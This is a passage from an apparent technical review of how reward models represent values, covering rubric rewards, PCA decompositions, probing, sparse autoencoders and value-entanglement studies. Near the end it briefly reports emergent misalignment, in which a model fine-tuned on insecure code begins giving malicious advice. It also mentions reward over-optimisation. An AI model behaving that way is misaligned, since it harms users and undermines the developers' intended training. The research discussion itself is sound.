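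Fitting only fourteen weights leaves little room for overfitting, which probably explains much of the advantage. Neither test withheld combinations of features from training, so the results don't show how well the models score new combinations. The advantage may also depend on having little data. One of the reference models, an ordinary reward model trained on a larger dataset, had a win rate of 82.9% on HH-RLHF, slightly above the GPT-3.5 version's 81.0%.

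### Whether the named scores measure what their names suggest

The weights depend on which language model rates the features, so they can't be read directly as a list of what people care about. Both compositional models learned from the same human judgements on HH-RLHF, but readability has a weight of +0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with Flan-T5's. The weight of helpfulness falls from 0.246 to 0.037. Because the human judgements are the same, the change of sign must arise either because the two language models apply the word "readability" differently or because the regression divides the weight differently among overlapping features, such as readability and ease of understanding.

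The ratings can also mix qualities that the prompts keep separate. Go and colleagues give an example in which one answer about the history of the *Mona Lisa* correctly attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci and another attributes it to Gian Lorenzo Bernini. Both answers are short and plain, yet GPT-3.5 rated the correct one 1.9 standard deviations higher for readability. It may have given higher ratings on every quality to an answer it judged to be good. If so, giving readability more weight would also reward accuracy, but the formula would not show this.

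Weighted sums of ratings have since become common under the name of rubrics. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the simple form of a rubric-based reward as a weighted sum of feature scores, typically from a language model. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents a method that learns both the criteria and their weights from comparisons, then selects the most relevant criteria for each prompt. The method might therefore score honesty only for some prompts.

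*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026) proposes an alternative to adding up points for satisfied criteria. It treats the criteria like exam questions. Each has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and the pattern of passes and failures gives an estimate of the answer's quality. Training a small language model on this reward raised its average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard method. In the usual two-parameter exam model, though, estimated quality rises with the total discrimination of the criteria an answer passes, so answers judged on the same criteria are still ranked by a weighted sum, with better-chosen weights.

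### Finding the parts by principal component analysis

All these methods depend on someone, or some language model, naming the right criteria. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extracted the parts from ordinary comparisons instead. They ran 550,000 pairs of answers through a network and recorded how its last internal layer differed between the chosen answer and the rejected one:

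$$z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad C\,w_j = v_j\,w_j$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers in that layer, 2,048 of them in the smallest network. Principal component analysis finds the direction $w_1$ along which the differences vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most, and so on. $v_j$ is the amount of variation along $w_j$. Each direction gives every answer a score, $w_j \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and Luo and colleagues call the collection a decomposed reward model.

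To fit the model to a new person, they compute the average Bradley–Terry loss $L_j$ of each direction on a few of that person's choices, and weight the directions accordingly:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j k_j\, w_j \cdot \phi(x,y), \qquad k_j = \frac{e^{-L_j}}{\sum_m e^{-L_m}}$$

A direction that predicts the choices well gets a larger weight, and the network needs no further training. The team used the top 100 directions. The table shows accuracy, after five examples of each preference, on a test set where users want different qualities, such as humour or scientific rigour.

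| Method | Features from Gemma-2B reward model | Features from Llama3-8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained score, no examples | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Random directions, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random directions, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With the smaller network, uniform random directions provided 13.4 of the 18.6 points of improvement. Much of the gain therefore came from having many directions to choose from and five relevant examples, which the single trained score didn't have. The principal components still added more than 5 points over the better set of random directions in both columns. The components mattered more when the features came from a chatbot that wasn't a reward model. In that case, random directions reached 63.0%, a single trained score 74.6% and principal components 79.6%. On the general benchmark RewardBench, with 15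 examples per category, the decomposition raised accuracy from 73.3% to 81.4% for the Gemma model and from 87.1% to 88.5% for the Llama model.

A principal component may not correspond to a single value. Suppose the network encodes honesty and kindness at right angles, and the differences between answers vary equally in both, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The first principal component is then honesty plus kindness, which accounts for three quarters of the variation, and the second is honesty minus kindness. The method guarantees that the components are at right angles, but each one mixes honesty and kindness.

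The components also depend very little on what people chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns $z_i$ into $-z_i$, which leaves the product $z_i z_i^{\top}$ unchanged. The choices affect $C$ only through the average difference, which Luo and colleagues set to zero by normalising the data. The analysis therefore finds how the two answers in a pair tend to differ. A new person's preferences enter later, through the weights. However, a network already trained as a reward model may more strongly encode the things people care about.

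Luo and colleagues tested how well individual components predict particular preferences. With the Gemma model, component 9 was best for humour, at 96.4%, and tied with component 26 for user-friendliness. Component 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The best predictors therefore didn't match the named qualities one to one. The test sets were small, with as few as about 80 pairs per quality. On 80 pairs, the best of 100 components guessing at random would get about 64% right. Luck can't explain 96.4%, but it may explain which of several good components came first. The team didn't examine the components by hand to find out what each one represents.

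### Features that people share

People's disagreements provide another way to find the parts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes reward-feature models, which give person $h$ the score

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{h,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Everyone shares the $d$ features $\phi_j$, and each person has their own weights. Training fits the features and every rater's weights together, so the data must record who made each judgement. To add a new person, developers freeze the features and fit only that person's weights, using logistic regression on a few of their choices.

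The researchers tested this with simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of an answer, including its length and number of adverbs, which allows $2^{13}$ = 8,192 different raters. The reward model started from a two-billion-parameter language model and had to learn useful features from the raters' choices alone. For 500 new raters, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly after 10 examples from each. It adapted well with 30 examples, and more examples helped only slightly.

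With the same 10 examples, refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not improve it. The model's features apparently didn't capture what these raters disagreed about. This seems to conflict with the success of decomposed reward models, which also used features from ordinary reward models, but the tests differ a lot. A reward model is more likely to encode humour or user-friendliness than the number of adverbs.

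Each simulated rater's preferences were a weighted sum of the 13 features, so the experiment shows that the method can recover additive preferences from choices, not that people have them. In a somewhat more realistic test, the researchers used existing reward models as raters, 8 for one dataset and 10 for another. They held out each rater in turn and adapted to it with 50 examples. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but each of these raters already represented an average over many people.

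The paper also derives a bound on the error. For a fixed number of judgements, the bound is smallest when every judgement comes from a different rater. With a fixed set of raters, some error remains however many judgements each makes.

Even with perfect predictions, the learned features may not be the ones people would name. If a person's score is $3h + k$, with $h$ for honesty and $k$ for kindness, we can define $s = h + k$ and $d = h - k$ and write the same score as $2s + d$. The same substitution works for every other person's weights. More generally, for any invertible matrix $A$,

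$$w_h \cdot \phi = \big(A^{-\top} w_h\big) \cdot \big(A\phi\big)$$

so no amount of choice data can show which set of features is the right one. Some of the best results came from models with 32 learned features, which can't match 13 real ones one to one.

The formula also doesn't limit how the network computes each feature. For example, a network could reproduce the first section's table of the amateur writer's sixteen answers by using sixteen features, each equal to 1 for one kind of answer and 0 for all others, with the table's entries as weights. Its score would be a weighted sum of the last layer, but the model would be a look-up table. The linear final layer of an ordinary reward model is therefore no evidence that the model has separated anyone's values, since the layers below can mix honesty, kindness and length in whatever way training produces. The next section covers methods of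 looking for separate parts inside a trained network, such as Reward Basis Decomposition.

### Training a preference score and attribute scores together

Weighted sums can also give way to an arrangement in which the separate scores influence the overall score only through a shared network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two kinds of output, called heads, to one network. A preference head learns from comparisons, while attribute heads learn to reproduce ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises

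$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S \cdot [f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)]\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert W_M^{\top} f(x,y) - a \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $f$ is the shared last layer, $w_S$ holds the weights of the preference head, $W_M$ holds those of the attribute heads, and $a$ is the list of attribute ratings. The two terms can use different texts.

The preference head and the attribute heads both improved. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the preference head's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68.2% to 72.8% in the larger of two training setups and from 64.2% to 71.0% in the smaller one. The best competing methods reached 71.5% and 69.5%, respectively. The average of the attribute heads improved more. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately.

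The joint model also resisted over-optimisation better than the ordinary reward model. Each model selected answers from sets generated by a small Gemma chatbot, and a separate, stronger reward model scored the selections. As the sets grew, up to 405 answers, the joint model's selections kept improving while the ordinary model's got worse. In a test with Mistral and unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary model showed no clear over-optimisation, but the joint model still did better.

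The preference head did about as well alone as when Zhang and colleagues averaged its score with the attribute scores, which is the most informative result for the question of separate values. The benefit seems to have come from training the shared network on attribute ratings, not from averaging the scores at the end. In one best-of-n test, averaging the scores of an ordinary reward model and a separately trained attribute model did worse than using the ordinary model alone.

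However, the loss does not require the attributes to have separate encodings. If helpful answers are usually also coherent in the training data, the heads for helpfulness and coherence can read almost the same direction. The joint model also received ratings that the ordinary one never saw, so some of its advantage may come from having more information about each answer.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar design for clips of behaviour. People record a reason for each choice, and an extra head learns to predict the reason.

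### Four added measurements

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses the extra information as input to the reward model rather than as output. The researchers gave each of ten pretrained models four measurements of every answer in HH-RLHF: its length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how close its meaning is to the prompt. The best of the ten, a DeBERTa-type reward model, improved as follows.

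| Input | ROC-AUC | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity to prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

The other nine models gained between 0.07 and 0.10 in ROC-AUC. These gains are large for measurements derived from the same text the models already receive as input. If they hold up elsewhere, ordinary training on comparisons can leave a reward model making poor use of something as basic as toxicity. The separate gains from the four measurements add up to 0.16, but using all four together gives a gain of 0.10, so the measurements probably contain overlapping information.

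The result is sometimes easy to mistake for support for additive scores, since the measurements have names and weights. But the formula for the score has three terms:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + \beta \cdot m(x,y) + \psi \cdot \big(h(x,y) \odot m(x,y)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the network's encoding of the text, $m$ is the list of four measurements, and the last term multiplies $h$ and $m$, so toxicity can count differently in different texts. Oprea and Bâra report that the measurements individually have weak effects and that their interactions influence what the model learns. Their comparison adds one measurement at a time and doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multiplied term.

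### Predicting a score without computing it the same way

Weighted sums of named qualities predict many human judgements, but this is weak evidence that ordinary reward models compute such sums internally. An additive model can do well on average while missing interactions that matter in a few cases, and Spangher and colleagues found that models trained on whole texts capture information that written criteria miss. A better test is to change a named quality and see whether the reward model's score moves as predicted.

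In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for the scores given by three ordinary reward models. They trained a language model to read two answers and name specific behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. They then rewrote the answers, adding each behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

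For one of the reward models, the best explanations reached 91.6% on a test of predicting which answer it preferred, but only 48.4% of the named behaviours changed both scores in the expected direction. The best figures for the other two reward models were 41.4% and 45.3%. An explanation can therefore correctly predict the preferred answer even when the behaviour it names didn't raise the score.

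The results also allow a rough check on additivity. If a behaviour always contributed the same amount and the rewrites changed nothing else, adding and removing it would either both work or both fail. For the first reward model, adding worked for 65.3% of behaviours and removing for 58.6%. Both worked for 48.4%, so about 27% worked in only one direction. This may be because some behaviours raise the score in one answer but not in another, which would be an interaction. Clumsy rewrites could also explain it, for instance if removing a friendly opening made the answer less clear.

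## What the internals of reward models and language models show

Rewriting an answer can change more than one feature at once. Researchers with a network's weights can instead examine and change its activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes from a text.

### Reading, removing and decomposing activations

To find a direction that tracks honesty, researchers run honest and dishonest texts through a network, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. They scale the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$. For a new text with activations $h$ at that layer, the dot product $h \cdot v$ estimates its honesty. If these estimates agree with human ratings, the layer contains information about honesty in linear form.

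This doesn't show that the score depends on honesty. A standard reward model's score is $w_r \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the model's last layer and $w_r$ is a vector of weights. If $v$ is at right angles to $w_r$, honesty can be perfectly readable from $h$ without affecting the score.

To test for dependence, researchers remove the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the component along $v$ sets the honesty reading to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. If the score changes, it depended on something along $v$, though another feature may share that direction. The score may also stay the same because other parts of the network supply the same information. Removal also needs controls, because almost any damage can change a network's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) switched off single components of GPT-2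 small, an early language model. Five components had larger effects on new data than random components or others in the same layer, but the evidence that these effects were specific to one task was weak.

Researchers can also replace activations instead of removing them. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this patching when the replacement comes from a run on another text. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used patching to check whether the parts of a reward model that visibly add most to the score also affect it most when patched. For one comparison about helpfulness, the last layer made the largest visible contribution, 5.6 points, but patching the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Across three comparisons in each of two reward models, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. Six comparisons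 are a small sample, but visible contributions were not a good guide to effects in any of them.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down without a prior list of features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild them as

$$h \approx d_0 + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction and $z_i$ is its strength in the text. The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of directions, but only a few can be active at once. A language model usually names each feature after reading the texts that activate it. In the last layer of a reward model, feature $i$ adds about $z_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i)$ to the score. This decomposition shows that a sum of a few features can approximate the activations. It doesn't show that the names are right, or that the network's earlier layers treat the features separately.

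### Two directions with a cosine of 0.5

Suppose a network encodes how moral a sentence is along one direction and how grammatical it is along another, and the cosine between the two is 0.5. A sentence with morality $m$ and grammaticality $g$ then has the activations $m\,v_m + g\,v_g$, and the readings are

$$\text{moral} = m + 0.5g, \qquad \text{grammatical} = g + 0.5m$$

If $m$ and $g$ vary independently and by the same amount, the two readings still have a correlation of 0.8. Removing the moral direction changes the grammatical reading to $0.75g$. This reading is weaker but no longer depends on morality, so removing one value's direction can improve a judgement about another.

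The overlap loses no information. A later layer could subtract half the moral reading from the grammatical one and also get $0.75g$. A reward model could therefore still compute correct scores from this encoding, even though it isn't factored in the strict sense, which requires right angles.

One reading may also be more distorted than the other. If morality varies three times as strongly as grammaticality, the moral reading correlates at 0.99 with morality and 0.16 with grammaticality. The grammatical reading correlates at 0.83 with morality and only 0.55 with grammaticality itself.

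### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, looked for this kind of overlap in general-purpose language models. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Each sentence had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for 68 in total. A second set of 68 sentences used correct grammar but mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's watch costing $25, $450 or $7,500.

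Two groups of 67 people rated the first set of sentences, one for morality and the other for grammaticality. Each sentence's score was the average of about 41 ratings. The morality and grammaticality scores had a correlation of only 0.05, so people judged the two qualities almost independently. The standard for economic value was the object's retail price.

The models rated the same sentences. Their moral ratings closely followed the human ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 in the models shown below, and barely changed with grammar or price. Their other ratings were more affected by qualities other than the one being rated.

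| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with human moral ratings | Economic ratings: with price | Economic ratings: with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

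Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of two grammatically correct sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to one about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Immoral and ungrammatical sentences might get similar ratings just because both are unusual, so Cho and colleagues repeated the test with sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar. The correlation between its moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40.

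The economic results are harder to interpret. Funding clean water has economic value of its own, and a model asked about the whole sentence might reasonably count it. Nobody collected human economic ratings, so it isn't clear that people would have based their ratings on the watch alone.

Cho and colleagues built a direction inside the models for each kind of value from separate texts, such as 48 good and 48 bad actions for the moral direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical readings of the test sentences had a correlation of 0.75 in the layer where they overlapped most. As in the ratings, morality affected the grammatical readings, but grammar didn't affect the moral ones. The example above predicts this if the network encodes morality more strongly. A single shared sense of good doesn't explain everything, because moral and economic readings had a positive correlation in early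 layers and a negative one in middle layers, as low as −0.80 in the same model.

Simple removal had unreliable effects, so Cho and colleagues subtracted the moral direction twice, which reverses the component along that direction instead of setting it to zero. In the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and a separate set of human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's grammatical ratings moved closer to the human ones, and the correlation between its economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change in any consistent way.

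The moral direction therefore did affect the other judgements. But in the two-direction example, double removal would overcorrect, giving a grammatical reading of $0.5g - 0.5m$ and making moral sentences look less grammatical. The improvement actually observed suggests a more complicated process, in which perhaps the reversed signal in one layer cancels part of the moral signal from others.

Cho and colleagues found similar overlap in models before and after instruction training, so training on human preferences isn't needed to produce it. They suspect the overlap comes from ordinary language, in which people use "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains. A reward model built on such a network would start with the overlap, and training on preference comparisons might or might not remove it.

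### Every one-word answer to a question

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models through their scores alone. They had each of ten reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

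The rankings varied a lot between models, including models from the same developer. In one model based on Gemma, the top answers were versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest included "killers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and "blacks", which both scored −9.25, close to the −9.31 for "killers". Christian and colleagues found that the models systematically undervalued references to several identity groups, and suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful answers. A reward model that had separated the harm in a statement from the people it mentions shouldn't do this. The models also gave higher scores to more common tokens, although word frequency shouldn't affect the score here.

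The models also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones when asked about the greatest thing, and did the reverse when asked about the worst thing. Their scores have to depend on the question somewhat, since a good answer to one question is a bad answer to the other. But if a word's score simply changed sign, the gaps between words would stay the same size, so the models seem to use a more complicated interaction between question and answer. This method doesn't test whether features of the same answer add up, because a one-word answer can't be both honest and kind.

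### Leanings inherited from the base model

The same developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. For the same question, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest. Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (ICLR 2026), using lists of words that psychologists had sorted by the values they express. The agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual achievement, and the communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to relationships.

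Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. Across 27 versions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This is good evidence of a difference in values, because a bias toward certain words would raise their rank for both kinds of question. A second word list gave less clear results. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction for both kinds of question, so they may well reflect such a bias.

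The Gemma and Llama language models differed in the same way before reward-model training. Each assigned higher probabilities to the words that its corresponding reward models preferred, both after pretraining on ordinary text and after instruction training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. But reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both others after 100,000. An existing pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still had a large gap, though their training method also preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its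 leanings.

What these reward models learned depended on both the starting network and the comparisons, as in the theory of confounded features. The experiments don't show whether the models encode agency and communion separately. Two networks could rank love and freedom differently because they weight the same two features differently or because they have learned different features.

### Reward models read through sparse autoencoders

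Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of reward models trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety. They kept 32 of the 16,384 features. The feature with the strongest contrast responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

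To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the comparisons that contributed most to safety training, swapped the winner and loser in a small share of them, and trained new reward models. Accuracy on safety fell sharply, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. This suggests the features identify training data that matters for safety. But the safety and chat tests use different prompts, so the result doesn't show that a reward model separates safety from helpfulness when scoring a single answer. The researchers also didn't change the features inside the network to see how its scores would change.

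In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder into the reward model itself. They keep the first half of a Llama model, pass its activations through the autoencoder, and compute the score as a weighted sum of the resulting features. In the eight-billion-parameter version, each answer activates at most 192 of 65,536 features. According to descriptions generated by GPT-4o, one feature responds to ethical considerations and another to calculations and programming.

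The score is additive in these features by design, apart from a small interaction that arises because a feature counts only if it is among the 192 strongest. Developers can change one feature's weight without changing the score of any answer in which that feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted substantially on the targeted data and very little elsewhere.

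The features aren't necessarily values, however. The feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, but correct and incorrect solutions could both activate it. Like the criterion of fitting tone, a feature might also contain an interaction. For example, it might respond to kindness only when the kindness is honest.

### One shared direction and many personal ones

People's disagreements might reveal separate values that an average hides. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal one:

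$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y) \cdot V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the last layer of an existing reward model, and the columns of $V$ are a few directions shared by all users. The weights $\bar w$ are also common to all users, and $\delta_u$ is how user $u$'s weights differ from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much these individual differences add.

The researchers first tested the method on 60 invented users with known preferences over ten concepts. All of them judged the same pairs of answers, and for 37% of the pairs at least two users disagreed. A single shared direction predicted 52% of new choices in one test, while each user's own direction predicted 91%.

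They then applied it to two collections of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, where the median user had supplied 225 comparisons, removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fitting personal weights to new users didn't help either, and with five examples it lowered accuracy by about one point. On PRISM, a user's own direction predicted their choices about as well as another user's direction did.

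To check that PRISM had enough data for the method to work, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial disagreement between two groups of users. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could find a strong disagreement of this kind. PRISM could still contain weaker disagreements, or ones that don't follow a fixed direction in this reward model's last layer. By contrast, reward models built from principal components were adapted successfully in another test, but users in that test wanted particular named qualities.

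On Community Alignment, the shared direction predicted 70.5% of new pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model. The cosine between the shared direction and the original weights was only 0.05, but their scores correlated at 0.75. Likewise, directions fitted to two separate halves of the users had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. This can happen because the activations of real texts vary much more in some directions than in others, so two directions can differ mainly where the texts hardly vary. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a network treats two things differently.

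The named directions can be unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts, then compared the directions computed from each model's texts. The cosine between them averaged 0.67 but was −0.25 for repetition, so the two repetition directions pointed partly in opposite ways. Splitting one model's texts in half gave cosines of 0.85 or more, so chance variation doesn't explain the disagreement. A small reported overlap between "safety" and some other direction may therefore reflect the style of whichever model wrote the examples.

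### How many dimensions a preference takes

The last step of a reward model depends on only one direction, $w_r$, so preference always appears one-dimensional there. The number of dimensions is informative only in earlier layers, or as a measure of how much a model has to learn.

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) studied a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, rather than a reward model. He compared the base and instruction-tuned versions on 80 pairs of answers, measuring how much more probable each version made the preferred answer. Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model increased this difference, mostly in the middle layers. Copying only the four strongest components of the tuned activations in one layer produced an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

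Chaudhury gives two very different figures for how much of the variation in the activations the four components capture, about 15% in the body of the paper and 98.6% in a table. If the second figure is right, the experiment replaced nearly all of the variation, and it is unsurprising that nearly the whole effect remained. The components also come from the tuned model's complete activations, which represent a text's topic and grammar as well as its merits, so the four components could reproduce the effect without any of them representing a value.

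A more theoretical argument is that values need to have few dimensions if anyone is to learn them from behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a certain method of learning from demonstrations succeeds with

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

examples, where $k$ is the number of features that a person's reward depends on, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\gamma$ determines how much the future counts. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a thousand features take about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features about 120 million. On this argument, the brain compresses many goals into a few signals before they influence behaviour. The compression would make people somewhat inconsistent, but it would also make their values much easier to learn.

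The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than the minimum, so it doesn't prove that learning with a thousand features is infeasible. It also assumes that the learner already has the features and needs only their weights. A direction for goodness in a network is a list of a few thousand numbers, but those numbers are meaningful only with the billions of weights that compute the activations. So values could vary along ten dimensions and still take a lot of knowledge to describe.

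A count of dimensions can even reflect a mistake in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models, formatted every chosen answer as ordinary text and every rejected one as a Python list. All the learned directions converged on this difference and predicted about 98% of new choices. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59% and the directions no longer converged.

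### Separate values or a general sense of good

Several results suggest that the directions for different qualities share a large component. In one of the reward models that Nadaf studied, directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had pairwise cosines of 0.53 to 0.92. Nadaf also found that adding a direction for confidence to the activations raised the score by 0.77 per unit, and adding one for hedging raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so their directions must contain something besides those two qualities.

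Eldagla and colleagues needed clearly distinct concepts for their synthetic users, but these were hard to find. They measured the effective rank of the concepts' directions, which for five directions of equal length is 5 if all are at right angles and 1 if all are parallel. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of only 1.54, and the directions for safety and values were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Some of this overlap may come from the texts rather than the network, because a language model asked to write an answer with bad values will often write an unsafe one.

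Cho and colleagues connect their results to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also begins to give malicious advice. They suggest that the harmful behaviour spreads because the network encoded different kinds of harm close together from the start.

When two values share a component, a network can still encode what is specific to each, but the specific part can be harder to use. Suppose a reward model encodes honesty and kindness along directions of length 1. If their cosine is 0.5, an honest kind answer is 1.73 units from a dishonest harsh one, and an honest harsh answer is 1 unit from a dishonest kind one. If the cosine is 0.98, the distances are 1.99 and 0.2. To make honesty worth 3 points and kindness 1, the final weights need a length of at least 3.1 at a cosine of 0.5 and at least 10.2 at 0.98. Training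 that favours small weights will tend to reward the two values similarly when they overlap this much, even if people care far more about honesty.

The most direct test would be to remove the honesty direction from a reward model and check whether its scores respond to kindness as before. None of these studies ran this test. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they changed the weights of safety features, but they compared the effects on two collections of answers, not on two values in the same answer.
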